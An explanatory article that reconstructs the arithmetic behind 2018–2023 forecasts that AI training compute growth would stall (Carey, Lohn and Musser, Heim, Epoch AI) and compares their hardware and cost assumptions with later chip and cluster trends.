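# Hardware assumptions in forecasts that AI compute growth would stall, compared with what chips and clusters delivered

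## How chips, money and time determine the size of a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The chips that do this work are called accelerators. They include graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and other chips built or adapted for neural-network arithmetic. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took some 1,600 times as much, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures.

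Forecasters care about training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better, and because outsiders can estimate it reasonably well. Between 2018 and 2023, several analysts concluded that its growth could not last. A stall forecast is a prediction that the growth of training compute will stop or slow sharply by a stated time or under stated conditions. Every stall forecast contains assumptions about how quickly chips will improve and how much anyone will pay for them, and two short equations can express those assumptions.

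### Chips and time

The first equation works from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, H the peak throughput of each chip, U the utilisation and L the duration of the run in seconds. Peak throughput is the maximum number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that the chip's maker specifies for a given number format. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. The European Commission (2025) gives companies the same formula for working out whether a model crosses the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act.

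We can also calculate C without knowing anything about the chips. For each token (a word or fragment of a word) that a language model processes in training, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) multiplied 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens to get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. They left out the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%.

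With C determined independently, we can solve the hardware equation for how long GPT-3 should have taken to train. OpenAI trained it on V100s, an NVIDIA GPU with a peak of 125 TFLOP/s (125 × 10¹² operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. We assume 30% utilisation, which *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommends for large language models.

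- Delivered speed of one chip: 125 × 10¹² × 0.30 = 37.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s
- Work done by one chip in a day: 37.5 × 10¹² × 86,400 = 3.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- Chip-days needed: 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 3.24 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 97,000

So the run needs about ten days on 10,000 chips, or about a hundred days on 1,000. (Grok 4's total would keep the same 10,000 V100s busy for 42 years.)

The real run was slower. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that OpenAI told them its V100s trained GPT-3 at 24.6 TFLOP/s, just under 20% of peak. At that rate, the run took 148,000 chip-days, or 14.8 days on 10,000 chips. An error of ten percentage points in the guessed utilisation therefore changed the answer by half. The figure of 10,000 chips is also uncertain. Patterson and his co-authors took it from an NVIDIA press release and noted that a longer run on 1,000 chips would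 give the same emissions estimate.

Outsiders usually know less about utilisation than about the other terms. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which the earliest stall forecasts were responding to, assumed 33% for GPUs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, puts large runs at 30–50%, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives 20–60%. Utilisation falls below 100% partly because chips have to wait for data from memory and for the results of other calculations.

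There is little evidence that utilisation rises as engineers gain experience. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% during the steady phase of pretraining, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Beam was trained on NVIDIA's B300, which has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. Compared with the V100s used for GPT-3, peak throughput per chip was 18 times as high and delivered throughput about 19 times as high, so nearly all of the gain came from the higher peak. However, two runs of quite different models are too few to establish a trend.

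### Money

The second equation works from the budget:

C = spending × computation per dollar

Computation per dollar is called price-performance. The two equations describe the same quantity. If one chip costs p dollars per second, spending is N × L × p and computation per dollar is H × U ÷ p. Their product is N × L × H × U, the hardware equation, because p cancels.

Suppose, for illustration, that a V100 rents for $2 an hour. At 30% utilisation, a dollar buys 6.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and training GPT-3 costs about $4.7 million. At the lower utilisation OpenAI measured, it costs about $7.1 million.

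Because the price p is in the denominator, a faster chip does not always provide more compute per dollar. A chip with twice the throughput at two and a half times the price provides 20% less. A lab might still want it, since a cluster (a set of accelerators networked closely enough to train one model together) is easier to build from fewer, faster chips, but it would not help a lab limited by its budget. Patterson and colleagues note that cloud companies aim for performance relative to total cost of ownership, which includes electricity as well as the cost of chips, cooling and buildings spread over their working lives.

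The paper's own comparison shows that peak figures can rank chips in the wrong order. The V100 and Google's TPU v3 have almost identical peaks, 125 and 123 TFLOP/s, but on large language models the TPU v3 delivered 34 to 48 TFLOP/s and the V100 delivered 24.6. The V100 had 1.5 times the TPU v3's peak performance per watt, yet the TPU v3 delivered 2.0 times as much performance per watt in practice. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two chips ran different models and the paper was written mostly by Google employees. The reversal is still large enough to matter for forecasts based on peak figures.

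Price-performance also improves in jumps. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts its growth at 49% a year since 2023, in constant 2025 dollars. Hardly any of that growth came before mid-2024, so an analyst who had measured only that period would have concluded that progress had stopped. Price-performance then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation grew to a majority of new spending.

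### What a growth rate has to state

"Chips improve by 40% a year" means little without a number format and a price basis.

Chips perform more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. On NVIDIA's H100, 8-bit arithmetic typically runs about twice as fast as 16-bit, according to Erben and colleagues. The standard way of counting training compute gives every operation the same weight, whatever its precision. OpenAI counted that way in 2018, Epoch AI does so in its database, and the European Commission requires it. A lab that switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore nearly double its training compute on the chips it already owns, whether or not an 8-bit operation is worth as much as a 16-bit one. A series that starts with 32-bit peaks and ends with 8-bit peaks likewise mixes a change of format with an improvement in chips. Missing details about precision and hardware use can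 also make estimates for single models uncertain. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one V100. The researchers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's special matrix circuits, so the estimate of its compute could shift by a factor of four.

A forecaster can measure the price of a chip by what it costs to buy, what it costs to rent, or what it costs the company that owns it. If a cluster costs $5 million and lasts three years, the hardware cost of a one-month run is $5 million when counting the full purchase price, or about $140,000 when counting only that month's share. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns of a further gap between what technology companies pay internally and what their customers pay. Google may get an hour on a TPU for less than its customers do, but it also paid to develop several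 generations of the chip. A forecast can use any of these bases, as long as the starting cost and the ceiling use the same one.

Growth rates also come in two forms, and the literature switches between them freely. A doubling time is the time in which a quantity growing at a constant rate doubles. If something grows by a factor g each year, its doubling time in months is

12 × log 2 ÷ log g

and in the other direction, a doubling time of T months means an annual factor of 2 raised to the power 12/T.

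| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training (Epoch AI) | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 21 months |
| Moore's law, as OpenAI stated it | 1.41× | 24 months |

By the second equation, the annual growth factor for compute equals the factor for spending times the factor for price-performance. Epoch AI's figures roughly agree. Spending grew by a factor of 3.5 a year and price-performance by 1.49, which gives 5.2 for compute, against an observed 5. The series cover different years, so part of that agreement is luck. Compute doubled about 2.3 times a year, and spending accounted for 1.8 of those doublings. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending and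 a smaller part to better hardware.

### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

The fastest rate in the table is also the oldest and comes from a May 2018 post by OpenAI. The post covered well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. They ranged from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. Compute per run had risen more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, as AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, quoted it at the time, so early replies use that figure.

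OpenAI estimated the compute used in each training run by counting operations where it could, and from GPU time otherwise. It used both methods for AlexNet. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), while two GPUs running for five and a half days at 33% utilisation gave 0.0058. OpenAI hoped its estimates were right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show growth by a factor of 300,000.

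Better chips explained only part of the rise. OpenAI attributed it mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. By its account, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs rated at 1–2 TFLOP/s, while the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs rated at 5–10 TFLOP/s. Chips had become about five times faster, and the number used for each result had grown about tenfold.

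OpenAI did not forecast a stall. It expected gains from the many startups then designing AI-only chips, some of which promised much more computation per watt within a year or two, and perhaps from rearranging existing hardware to do the same work for less money. It also thought that several recent methods for using many chips in parallel could be combined so that their gains multiplied, such as searching over many network designs at once while training each design on many chips. Spending could also grow. The largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Most neural-network computing went to running finished models, so companies already had, or could justify buying, much larger fleets of chips. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

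In the same post, OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually stop the growth in parallelism and physics would stop the gains in chip efficiency. But it judged that the trend could continue for several more years given enough economic incentive, and that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

### The common form of a stall forecast

The forecasters who disagreed asked when OpenAI's trend would reach its limits. Carey (2018) did so within two months, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. According to a later essay, *On AI and Compute*, he argued that compute was doubling every 3.5 months while the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. Spending had to make up the difference, and he expected it to soon become too high even for a company the size of Google or Amazon.

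Stated generally, an argument of this type needs a trend in compute, a rate of hardware improvement and a ceiling. With spending as the ceiling, the calculation is

years until the stall = log (ceiling ÷ current spending) ÷ log (growth of compute ÷ growth of price-performance)

OpenAI's own figures can be used to estimate when spending would limit growth. The estimate starts from $5 million of hardware in 2018 and assumes, very generously, that one training run could use the world's entire $1 trillion hardware budget. Spending could then grow by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. If compute doubles every 3.4 months and price-performance every two years, spending has to double about three times a year and reaches the ceiling after 5.8 years, in early 2024. Some kind of slowdown was therefore close to certain for anyone who accepted the inputs, so the disagreement was bound to be about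 whether they were right.

The growth rate of compute affects the date of the stall more than the spending ceiling or the pace of hardware improvement does. Raising the ceiling tenfold, to more money than the world spent on hardware, postpones the stall by only 1.1 years, and doubling the pace of hardware improvement postpones it by about as much. But if compute grows 5-fold a year instead of 11.5-fold, the stall moves out to 9.7 years. That drop in growth is arguably itself a slowdown, which is one reason it matters exactly what each forecast predicted.

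Any term in the hardware equation can have a limit, not only money. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so a lab starting from GPT-3's 20% can gain at most a factor of five. Training time has a softer limit. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 1.4-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, supplying about a third of all scaling since 2018. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and on trend labs would reach that length around 2027. The number of chips depends on how many the world can make. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, but after that their growth is tied more closely to chip production.

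Of their inputs, the early forecasters had most reason to doubt the trend itself, which was based on only a few years of data. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* compared OpenAI's trend line with the largest runs of the next three years and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, where the line implied about ten. In 2024 Epoch AI analyzed a much larger set of models and also found that growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the end point of OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise, because most of their compute went into simulating games of Go and because including them made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

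## Forecasts that training costs would outrun budgets

In a July 2018 post on the AI Impacts site, Ryan Carey asked how much compute researchers could reach before the money ran out, so that he could compare the answer with estimates of the compute needed to simulate a human brain. The economic half of the post needs only four inputs and simple arithmetic.

### Carey's calculation

The largest experiment in OpenAI's data was AlphaGo Zero, and Carey had to estimate its cost from incomplete information. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said that the company trained the system on hardware costing as much as $35 million, which other projects also used. After adjusting for the sharing and for extras such as electricity, Carey got $10–30 million. He made a second estimate from the public rental price of Google's TPUs, $6.50 an hour. At that price the final run alone would have cost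 $35 million, but he guessed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth as high. That put the final run at about $3 million and the whole experiment, including earlier trials, at $3–10 million. He settled on $10 million as his estimate for the whole experiment.

Carey used the doubling time OpenAI had first published for training compute, 3.5 months. For the price of compute, he used a range based on two figures from AI Impacts. Over the previous quarter-century, the computation a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every four years, or doubled every 1.2 years. More recent data for single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic showed a tenfold gain only every 12 years or so, or a doubling every 3.6 years.

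Carey then set two ceilings on spending for a single experiment. Amazon and Google were spending $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion a year on research and development, so he assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion. He allowed the US government 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. The Manhattan Project had cost nearly 1% of the country's 1945 GDP, spread over three years, and NASA's budget had peaked at about 0.5% of GDP during the Apollo program.

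The sum is easiest in tenfold steps. For the government's ceiling it runs as follows:

- Growth of compute: (12 ÷ 3.5) × log₁₀ 2 = 1.03 tenfold steps a year
- Growth of computation per dollar: 1 ÷ 12 = 0.08 steps a year, or 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25
- Growth of cost: 1.03 − 0.08 = 0.95 steps a year, or 1.03 − 0.25 = 0.78
- Distance to the ceiling: log₁₀ ($200 billion ÷ $10 million) = 4.30 steps
- Time to the ceiling: 4.30 ÷ 0.95 = 4.5 years, or 4.30 ÷ 0.78 = 5.5 years

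Carey's own answer was five to six years. The difference comes from an error in one of his footnotes. Compute on OpenAI's trend took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, and he used that number in a subtraction that should have used 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting the error makes his dates three to ten months earlier but does not affect his argument.

| Ceiling on one experiment | Years from July 2018, by Carey's method | Years, corrected |
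|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (a large company) | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| $200 billion (the US government) | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| $200 billion, with compute 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

The last row covers specialised chips. Carey asked what would happen if they cut the price of compute by a factor of 1,000 on top of the ordinary trend, without trying to forecast how good they would be. He found that this would add three to four years. The low end of his headline range of 3.5 to 10 years therefore assumes a company using ordinary chips, and the high end assumes a government using the cheaper specialised ones.

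Errors in the other inputs have little effect by comparison. If AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million rather than $10 million, every date comes seven or eight months earlier. Carey noted that total US spending on nuclear weapons reached about 4.5% of GDP for several years. Using that share as the ceiling delays the government's limit by eight to ten months.

Carey claimed that OpenAI's trend could not outlast this window "absent large increases in GDP". He called his figures upper bounds and allowed that the trend might stop sooner, suddenly or gradually, for instance if AI research proved less useful than people expected. He thought that once the trend ended, Moore's law could become prominent again and the largest experiments would keep growing slowly. Even at the near end of his range, one experiment would use 1.3 × 10⁷ petaflop/s-days, or about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 7,000 times as much as AlphaGo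 Zero.

OpenAI was more hopeful. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, had told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey called this bold. Under his model, private organisations would have dropped out within the five years, and the government could have kept going for at most one more year.

After Carey asked how much the richest actors could pay, Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, replied on the same site and questioned how much they would get for the money. According to *On AI and Compute*, he argued that OpenAI had shown that the field's progress had taken an enormous increase in compute. Each further increase should therefore be expected to achieve less than people had assumed, and progress at the current pace was unsustainable. In AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* he compared AI with drug development,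 where spending has grown exponentially and research tools have become far more powerful while the flow of new drugs has stayed about the same. He also cited a 2018 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about semiconductor manufacturing. He wrote that anyone who wanted to treat AI as an exception should have clear reasons, though he allowed that such reasons might exist.

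If Garfinkel was right, the practical limit on spending was below $20 billion, because a company stops paying when results disappoint, well before it runs out of money. But he gave no figure for that limit, and probably no one could have in 2018.

### Lohn and Musser's comparison with US GDP

Three years later, developers had fallen well behind the trendline. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimated that a training run would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute to catch up. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5–12 million, and chips' performance per dollar had not improved much since, so such a run would have cost between $500 million and $1.2 billion.

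Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, used this kind of comparison to forecast when the cost of training the largest model would exceed US GDP. Their report, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), shares its title with OpenAI's post.

Lohn and Musser priced compute at Google's cloud rental rates, reasoning that these already include buildings, cooling and staff. At the advertised maximum speed of Google's TPU v3, one petaflop/s-day took 57 hours and cost about $450. That speed is about 420 TFLOP/s, so the price is for a unit of several chips. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million more likely, since no real run reaches 100% utilisation, but kept the lower price to avoid exaggerating how fast costs were rising.

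The forecasts' starting cost was for a model that nobody had trained. OpenAI's trendline implied a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million. Actual models used much less compute. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when the trendline was at 20,000, and researchers at NVIDIA had estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need 42,000.

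The central calculation starts from the hypothetical model and holds the price of compute constant:

- Starting cost, end of 2021: $450 million
- Ceiling: US GDP, growing 3% a year from its 2019 level of about $21.4 trillion, which makes roughly $26 trillion in 2026
- Distance to the ceiling: log₂ ($26.3 trillion ÷ $450 million) = 15.8 doublings
- Time to the ceiling: 15.8 × 3.4 months = 54 months, which ends in June 2026

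That is the month Lohn and Musser gave. Earlier, the same line passes the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory, in October 2022, the $13.25 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, and the cost of a year of the Apollo program in October 2024. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, about $450 billion today. That is four times the share Carey had calculated from NASA's peak budget, but at this rate of growth a fourfold difference shifts the date by only seven months.

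They then assumed that the price of compute would fall. If computation per dollar doubles every four years, cost doubles every 3.66 months instead of every 3.4, and the crossing moves to November 2026. If it doubles every two years, the fastest improvement they considered, cost doubles every 3.96 months and the crossing moves to May 2027, a delay of only 11 months. Repeating the calculation with prices falling from the end of 2021 gives October 2026 and March 2027, so they probably started the decline somewhat earlier.

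The starting point matters about as much. If the projection begins with the trillion-parameter design, which they priced at $19.2 million in October 2021, the crossing comes in the summer of 2027.

### What they assumed about chips

Lohn and Musser treated constant prices as realistic because they found that the price of a given amount of computation had not fallen since 2017. Amazon's rental prices for GPUs had stayed the same since at least 2017, and Google's since at least 2019. They calculated that NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5% more computation per dollar than the V100 of 2017.

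The comparison behind that 5% uses 32-bit throughput. The A100 reached 19.5 TFLOP/s and rented for $2.94 an hour on Google's cloud. The V100 rented for $2.48 and reached between 14 and 16.4 TFLOP/s, depending on the version. The gain in throughput per dollar was therefore between 0.3% and 17.5%, and even the top of that range is small for three years of work by the leading chip designer.

But labs were no longer training their largest models in 32-bit arithmetic. Lohn and Musser noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at half precision, and that lower precision let NVIDIA's newest processors train models two to three times faster than in 2017. They expected little more from lower precision because removing too many bits hurts a model's performance, and they judged that the method was quickly reaching its practical limits.

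Counting the gains from lower precision would have moved their crossing date by five to 11 months. Dividing a two- to threefold gain in speed by the A100's higher rental price leaves 1.7 to 2.5 times as much computation per dollar after three years. That is a doubling every 2.2 to 4 years, which falls inside the range they had already tried. Their hardware assumption was pessimistic, but with compute doubling every 3.4 months, almost any assumption would have given a date in 2026 or 2027.

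### Chip supply and parallel training

Money was only one of their three constraints. Lohn and Musser also asked whether enough chips existed, and built up an estimate from sales figures:

- All makers together shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021. NVIDIA's share was 15.23%, or about 75 million a year.
- Data centres supplied 37% of NVIDIA's revenue. If they also took 37% of its chips, that is 28 million a year.
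- NVIDIA had about 80% of the market for data-centre accelerators, so the total was about 35 million a year.

As they acknowledged, the second step must overstate the number of chips, because a data-centre processor costs far more than a gaming card and the same revenue represents fewer chips. They also counted chips designed to run trained models, which are less suitable for training.

Next, Lohn and Musser supposed that a single run used all of these accelerators for three years, the usual working life of a chip. Three years of production is 105 million accelerators. They assumed that each would deliver 163 TFLOP/s, a speed NVIDIA's researchers had measured on A100s. Together the accelerators would perform 1.9 × 10¹⁰ petaflop/s-days in three years, about 19,000 times the trendline's level at the end of 2021. That is 14.2 doublings, or 48 months, so they put the limit at December 2025, half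 a year before the crossing with GDP.

The calculation holds constant the number of accelerators made each year and the speed of each one, though both had always grown. Lohn and Musser argued that large errors would not matter, because even ten times as many accelerators would move the limit only to December 2026. They also warned that scarcity could push prices up, since excess demand in 2021 had already driven GPUs to two or three times their retail price.

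Their remaining argument, for which they gave no date, concerned the difficulty of splitting a model across processors. Developers had once trained large models by giving each processor a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data, but the newest models no longer fitted on one processor. One copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters announced in 2021, took up 280 GPUs. Its developers spread the layers over 35 servers and split each layer across eight GPUs. Processors that share a model this way must constantly pass results to one another, and they spend more time waiting as their number rises. Lohn and Musser called managing this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They added that some experts doubted whether developers could spread transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, over many more processors at all. A later section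 describes how clusters actually grew.

CSET's 2022 paper "AI and Compute" predicted that compute growth would fall below its trendline within "two to three years at the latest", and thought it might already have done so, but expected growth to "slow rather than end abruptly", probably. It estimated that a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days (3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP), or 7,600 GPUs running for a year, at a cost of about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. At 163 TFLOP/s per GPU, that is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,400 times GPT-3's total. The paper considered this price well within the means of a national government, and the GPUs amounted to 0.2% of its estimate of annual supply. Of the paper's three constraints, only the difficulty of parallel training stood in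 the way of a run that size.

Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and on models built for particular uses, and they recommended that governments prioritize spending on training researchers over simply buying computing power. That advice holds only if growth slows so much that compute stops being the main source of progress, which the GDP calculation cannot establish. Even if the doubling time lengthened from the 3.4 months in OpenAI's trend to six months, compute would still quadruple every year.

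CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* again makes the milder claim that the compute used for the largest models was still growing in the early 2020s, but more slowly. It attributes the slowdown to the expense of training and running such models and to diminishing returns from scale for many capabilities.

### Heim and the slower trend

By the time Lennart Heim took up the question in 2023, forecasters had a slower trend to extrapolate. Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had co-written a 2022 study that found the compute used for leading models had doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s.

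The title of Heim's post, "This can't go on(?)", has a question mark in it, and his claim was correspondingly loose. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports it as a warning that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could theoretically exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. Meyer does not give the starting cost or the fall in prices behind that date. Other figures from the time allow a reconstruction, although Heim's own inputs may have differed:

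- Starting cost: $41 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023. This is Epoch AI's estimate, as quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).
- Growth of cost: compute grows 4-fold a year and computation per dollar 1.3-fold, the rates that Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave Meyer. Cost therefore grows 3.1-fold, or 0.49 tenfold steps a year.
- Ceiling: US GDP of $23.3 trillion, its 2021 level
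- Distance to the ceiling: log₁₀ ($23.3 trillion ÷ $41 million) = 5.75 steps
- Time to the ceiling: 5.75 ÷ 0.49 = 11.8 years, which ends around the start of 2035

The result fits Heim's date and depends little on the starting cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Starting from $100 million brings the crossing forward to early 2034. In a June 2023 interview, Heim spoke of large training runs that cost single-digit millions. Starting from $5 million in that month would put the crossing in early 2037.

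The growth rate matters far more. With OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and everything else unchanged, the reconstructed crossing comes in the spring of 2029, almost six years sooner. Most of the gap between Lohn and Musser's date of 2026 and Heim's of the mid-2030s therefore comes from the trends they extrapolated. Their hardware assumptions were similar, since Heim's 1.3-fold annual gain is a doubling about every 2.6 years, within the range Lohn and Musser had tested.

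Epoch AI made a similar calculation in January 2023. It started from $3.27 million, its estimate for the most expensive training run so far, and assumed that costs would grow by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. At that rate, costs would rise 4.85 orders of magnitude in 9.9 years and reach its ceiling of $233 billion, 1% of US GDP, in 2032. Epoch AI considered this a naive extrapolation and moved the date to 2040 after adjusting for reasons to expect slower growth.

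Its starting cost looks very low beside the $41 million for GPT-4, partly because of how the hardware was priced. The forum version of *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* explains that its estimates use the purchase price of hardware, which should be closer to the developer's true cost than the rental price. These estimates were often ten times lower than Heim's from the year before. With costs growing by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold difference equals about two years of growth.

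Heim's forecast is the least committal of the three. He gives the year in which the trend would become absurd, but not when developers would abandon it. He told Meyer that "at some point you will hit the limits", and that a developer would need very capable models to justify spending even 1% of GDP on one run. On the reconstructed trend, costs reach that level in late 2030. In the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said of the six-month doubling, "This might not continue forever, or this might continue for a long time."

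Some developers thought costs would rise even faster. According to Meyer, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow by 2025. The reconstructed trend does not reach $1 billion until early 2026 or $10 billion until early 2028.

### The assumptions side by side

The table gives dates as their authors published them, without the correction to Carey's arithmetic. Heim's inputs are the reconstructed ones.

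| Forecast | Starting cost | Doubling time of compute | Computation per dollar | Ceiling | Date the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | $10 million (AlphaGo Zero, including earlier trials) | 3.5 months | Tenfold every 4 to 12 years | $20 billion | Early 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey, US government | $10 million | 3.5 months | Tenfold every 4 to 12 years; 1,000-fold extra gain in the most generous case | $200 billion (1% of GDP) | Mid-2023 to mid-2024; 2028 in the most generous case |
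| Lohn and Musser, cost | Over $450 million (hypothetical model, end of 2021, cloud prices) | 3.4 months | Constant, or doubling every 4 or 2 years | US GDP | June 2026, November 2026 or May 2027 |
| Lohn and Musser, chip supply | Does not apply | 3.4 months | Does not apply; 163 TFLOP/s per accelerator | Every data-centre accelerator for three years | December 2025 |
| Epoch AI, unadjusted | $3.27 million (hardware prices) | About 6 months | 1.3-fold a year | $233 billion (1% of GDP) | 2032 |
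| Heim | $41 million (GPT-4) | 6 months | 1.3-fold a year | US GDP | Around the mid-2030s |

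## The argument that specialised chips would soon stop improving

Carey had allowed for specialised chips that would make compute 1,000 times cheaper, but he did not ask whether anyone could build them. By 2019 computer architects agreed that ordinary processors had almost stopped improving, but they disagreed about whether specialised chips, which are designed for one kind of work, would soon do the same.

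### Smaller transistors and the power limit

In 1965 Gordon Moore projected that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, write that this trend, known as Moore's law, began to slow around 2000, and that by 2018 chips fell short of Moore's projection by a factor of roughly 15.

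A second rule, Dennard scaling, explained how chips could become denser and faster without overheating. Robert Dennard had projected that each transistor would use less power as it shrank, so that a square millimetre of silicon would always use about the same amount. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its frequency. Suppose a new generation makes transistors 1.4 times smaller in each direction, and everything scales as Dennard projected:

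- Transistors per square millimetre: 1.4 × 1.4 = 2 times as many
- Frequency: 1.4 times as high
- Power per transistor: (1 ÷ 1.4) for capacitance × (1 ÷ 1.4²) for voltage × 1.4 for frequency = half as much
- Power per square millimetre: 2 × ½ = unchanged
- Operations per second per square millimetre: 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as many

Voltage could not keep falling, however, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak too much current. At constant voltage, the same step doubles the power per square millimetre. A designer who cannot remove the extra heat has to lower the frequency or leave part of the chip switched off, which engineers call "dark silicon". Either way, the gain per generation shrinks from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold.

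According to Hennessy and Patterson, Dennard scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012. In their data, general-purpose processors became about 50% faster each year between 1986 and 2002, but about 3% faster each year in the last years covered.

### Fuchs and Wentzlaff's accelerator wall

Specialisation was the obvious way to keep improving chips if transistors stopped improving, since a chip that does only one job can devote nearly all its transistors and power to it. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argued that the gains from specialisation would run out too. There are only so many ways to arrange a calculation on a fixed number of transistors, so once transistors stop improving, the gains from better arrangements must eventually shrink. The "accelerator wall" is the point where a chip is close to the best possible design.

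To find out how near that point was, the two Princeton researchers had to separate improvements in design from improvements in transistors. They collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and built a model of what a chip's physical properties alone should deliver. The model takes the size of the transistors, the area of the chip, its frequency and its power limit. They then calculated

return from design = measured gain ÷ gain expected from physical properties

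Custom Bitcoin-mining chips became about 510 times faster per square millimetre between 2012 and 2016. Better transistors alone should have made them 307 times faster. Better chip design therefore contributed a factor of about 1.7, and none of that gain came in the last two years.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff repeated this for four applications: video decoding and Bitcoin mining on custom fixed-function chips, video games on GPUs, and image recognition with neural networks on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. Only image recognition was an AI application. To project the remaining gains, they assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at the 5-nanometre generation, the last on the industry's roadmap at the time, and extended each application's trend to the best chip that generation would allow.

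| Application | Gain in speed so far | Part due to design | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 64× | None for the fastest chips | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Game graphics | 16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Image recognition | 22.5× | Up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin mining | 600× | About 2× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

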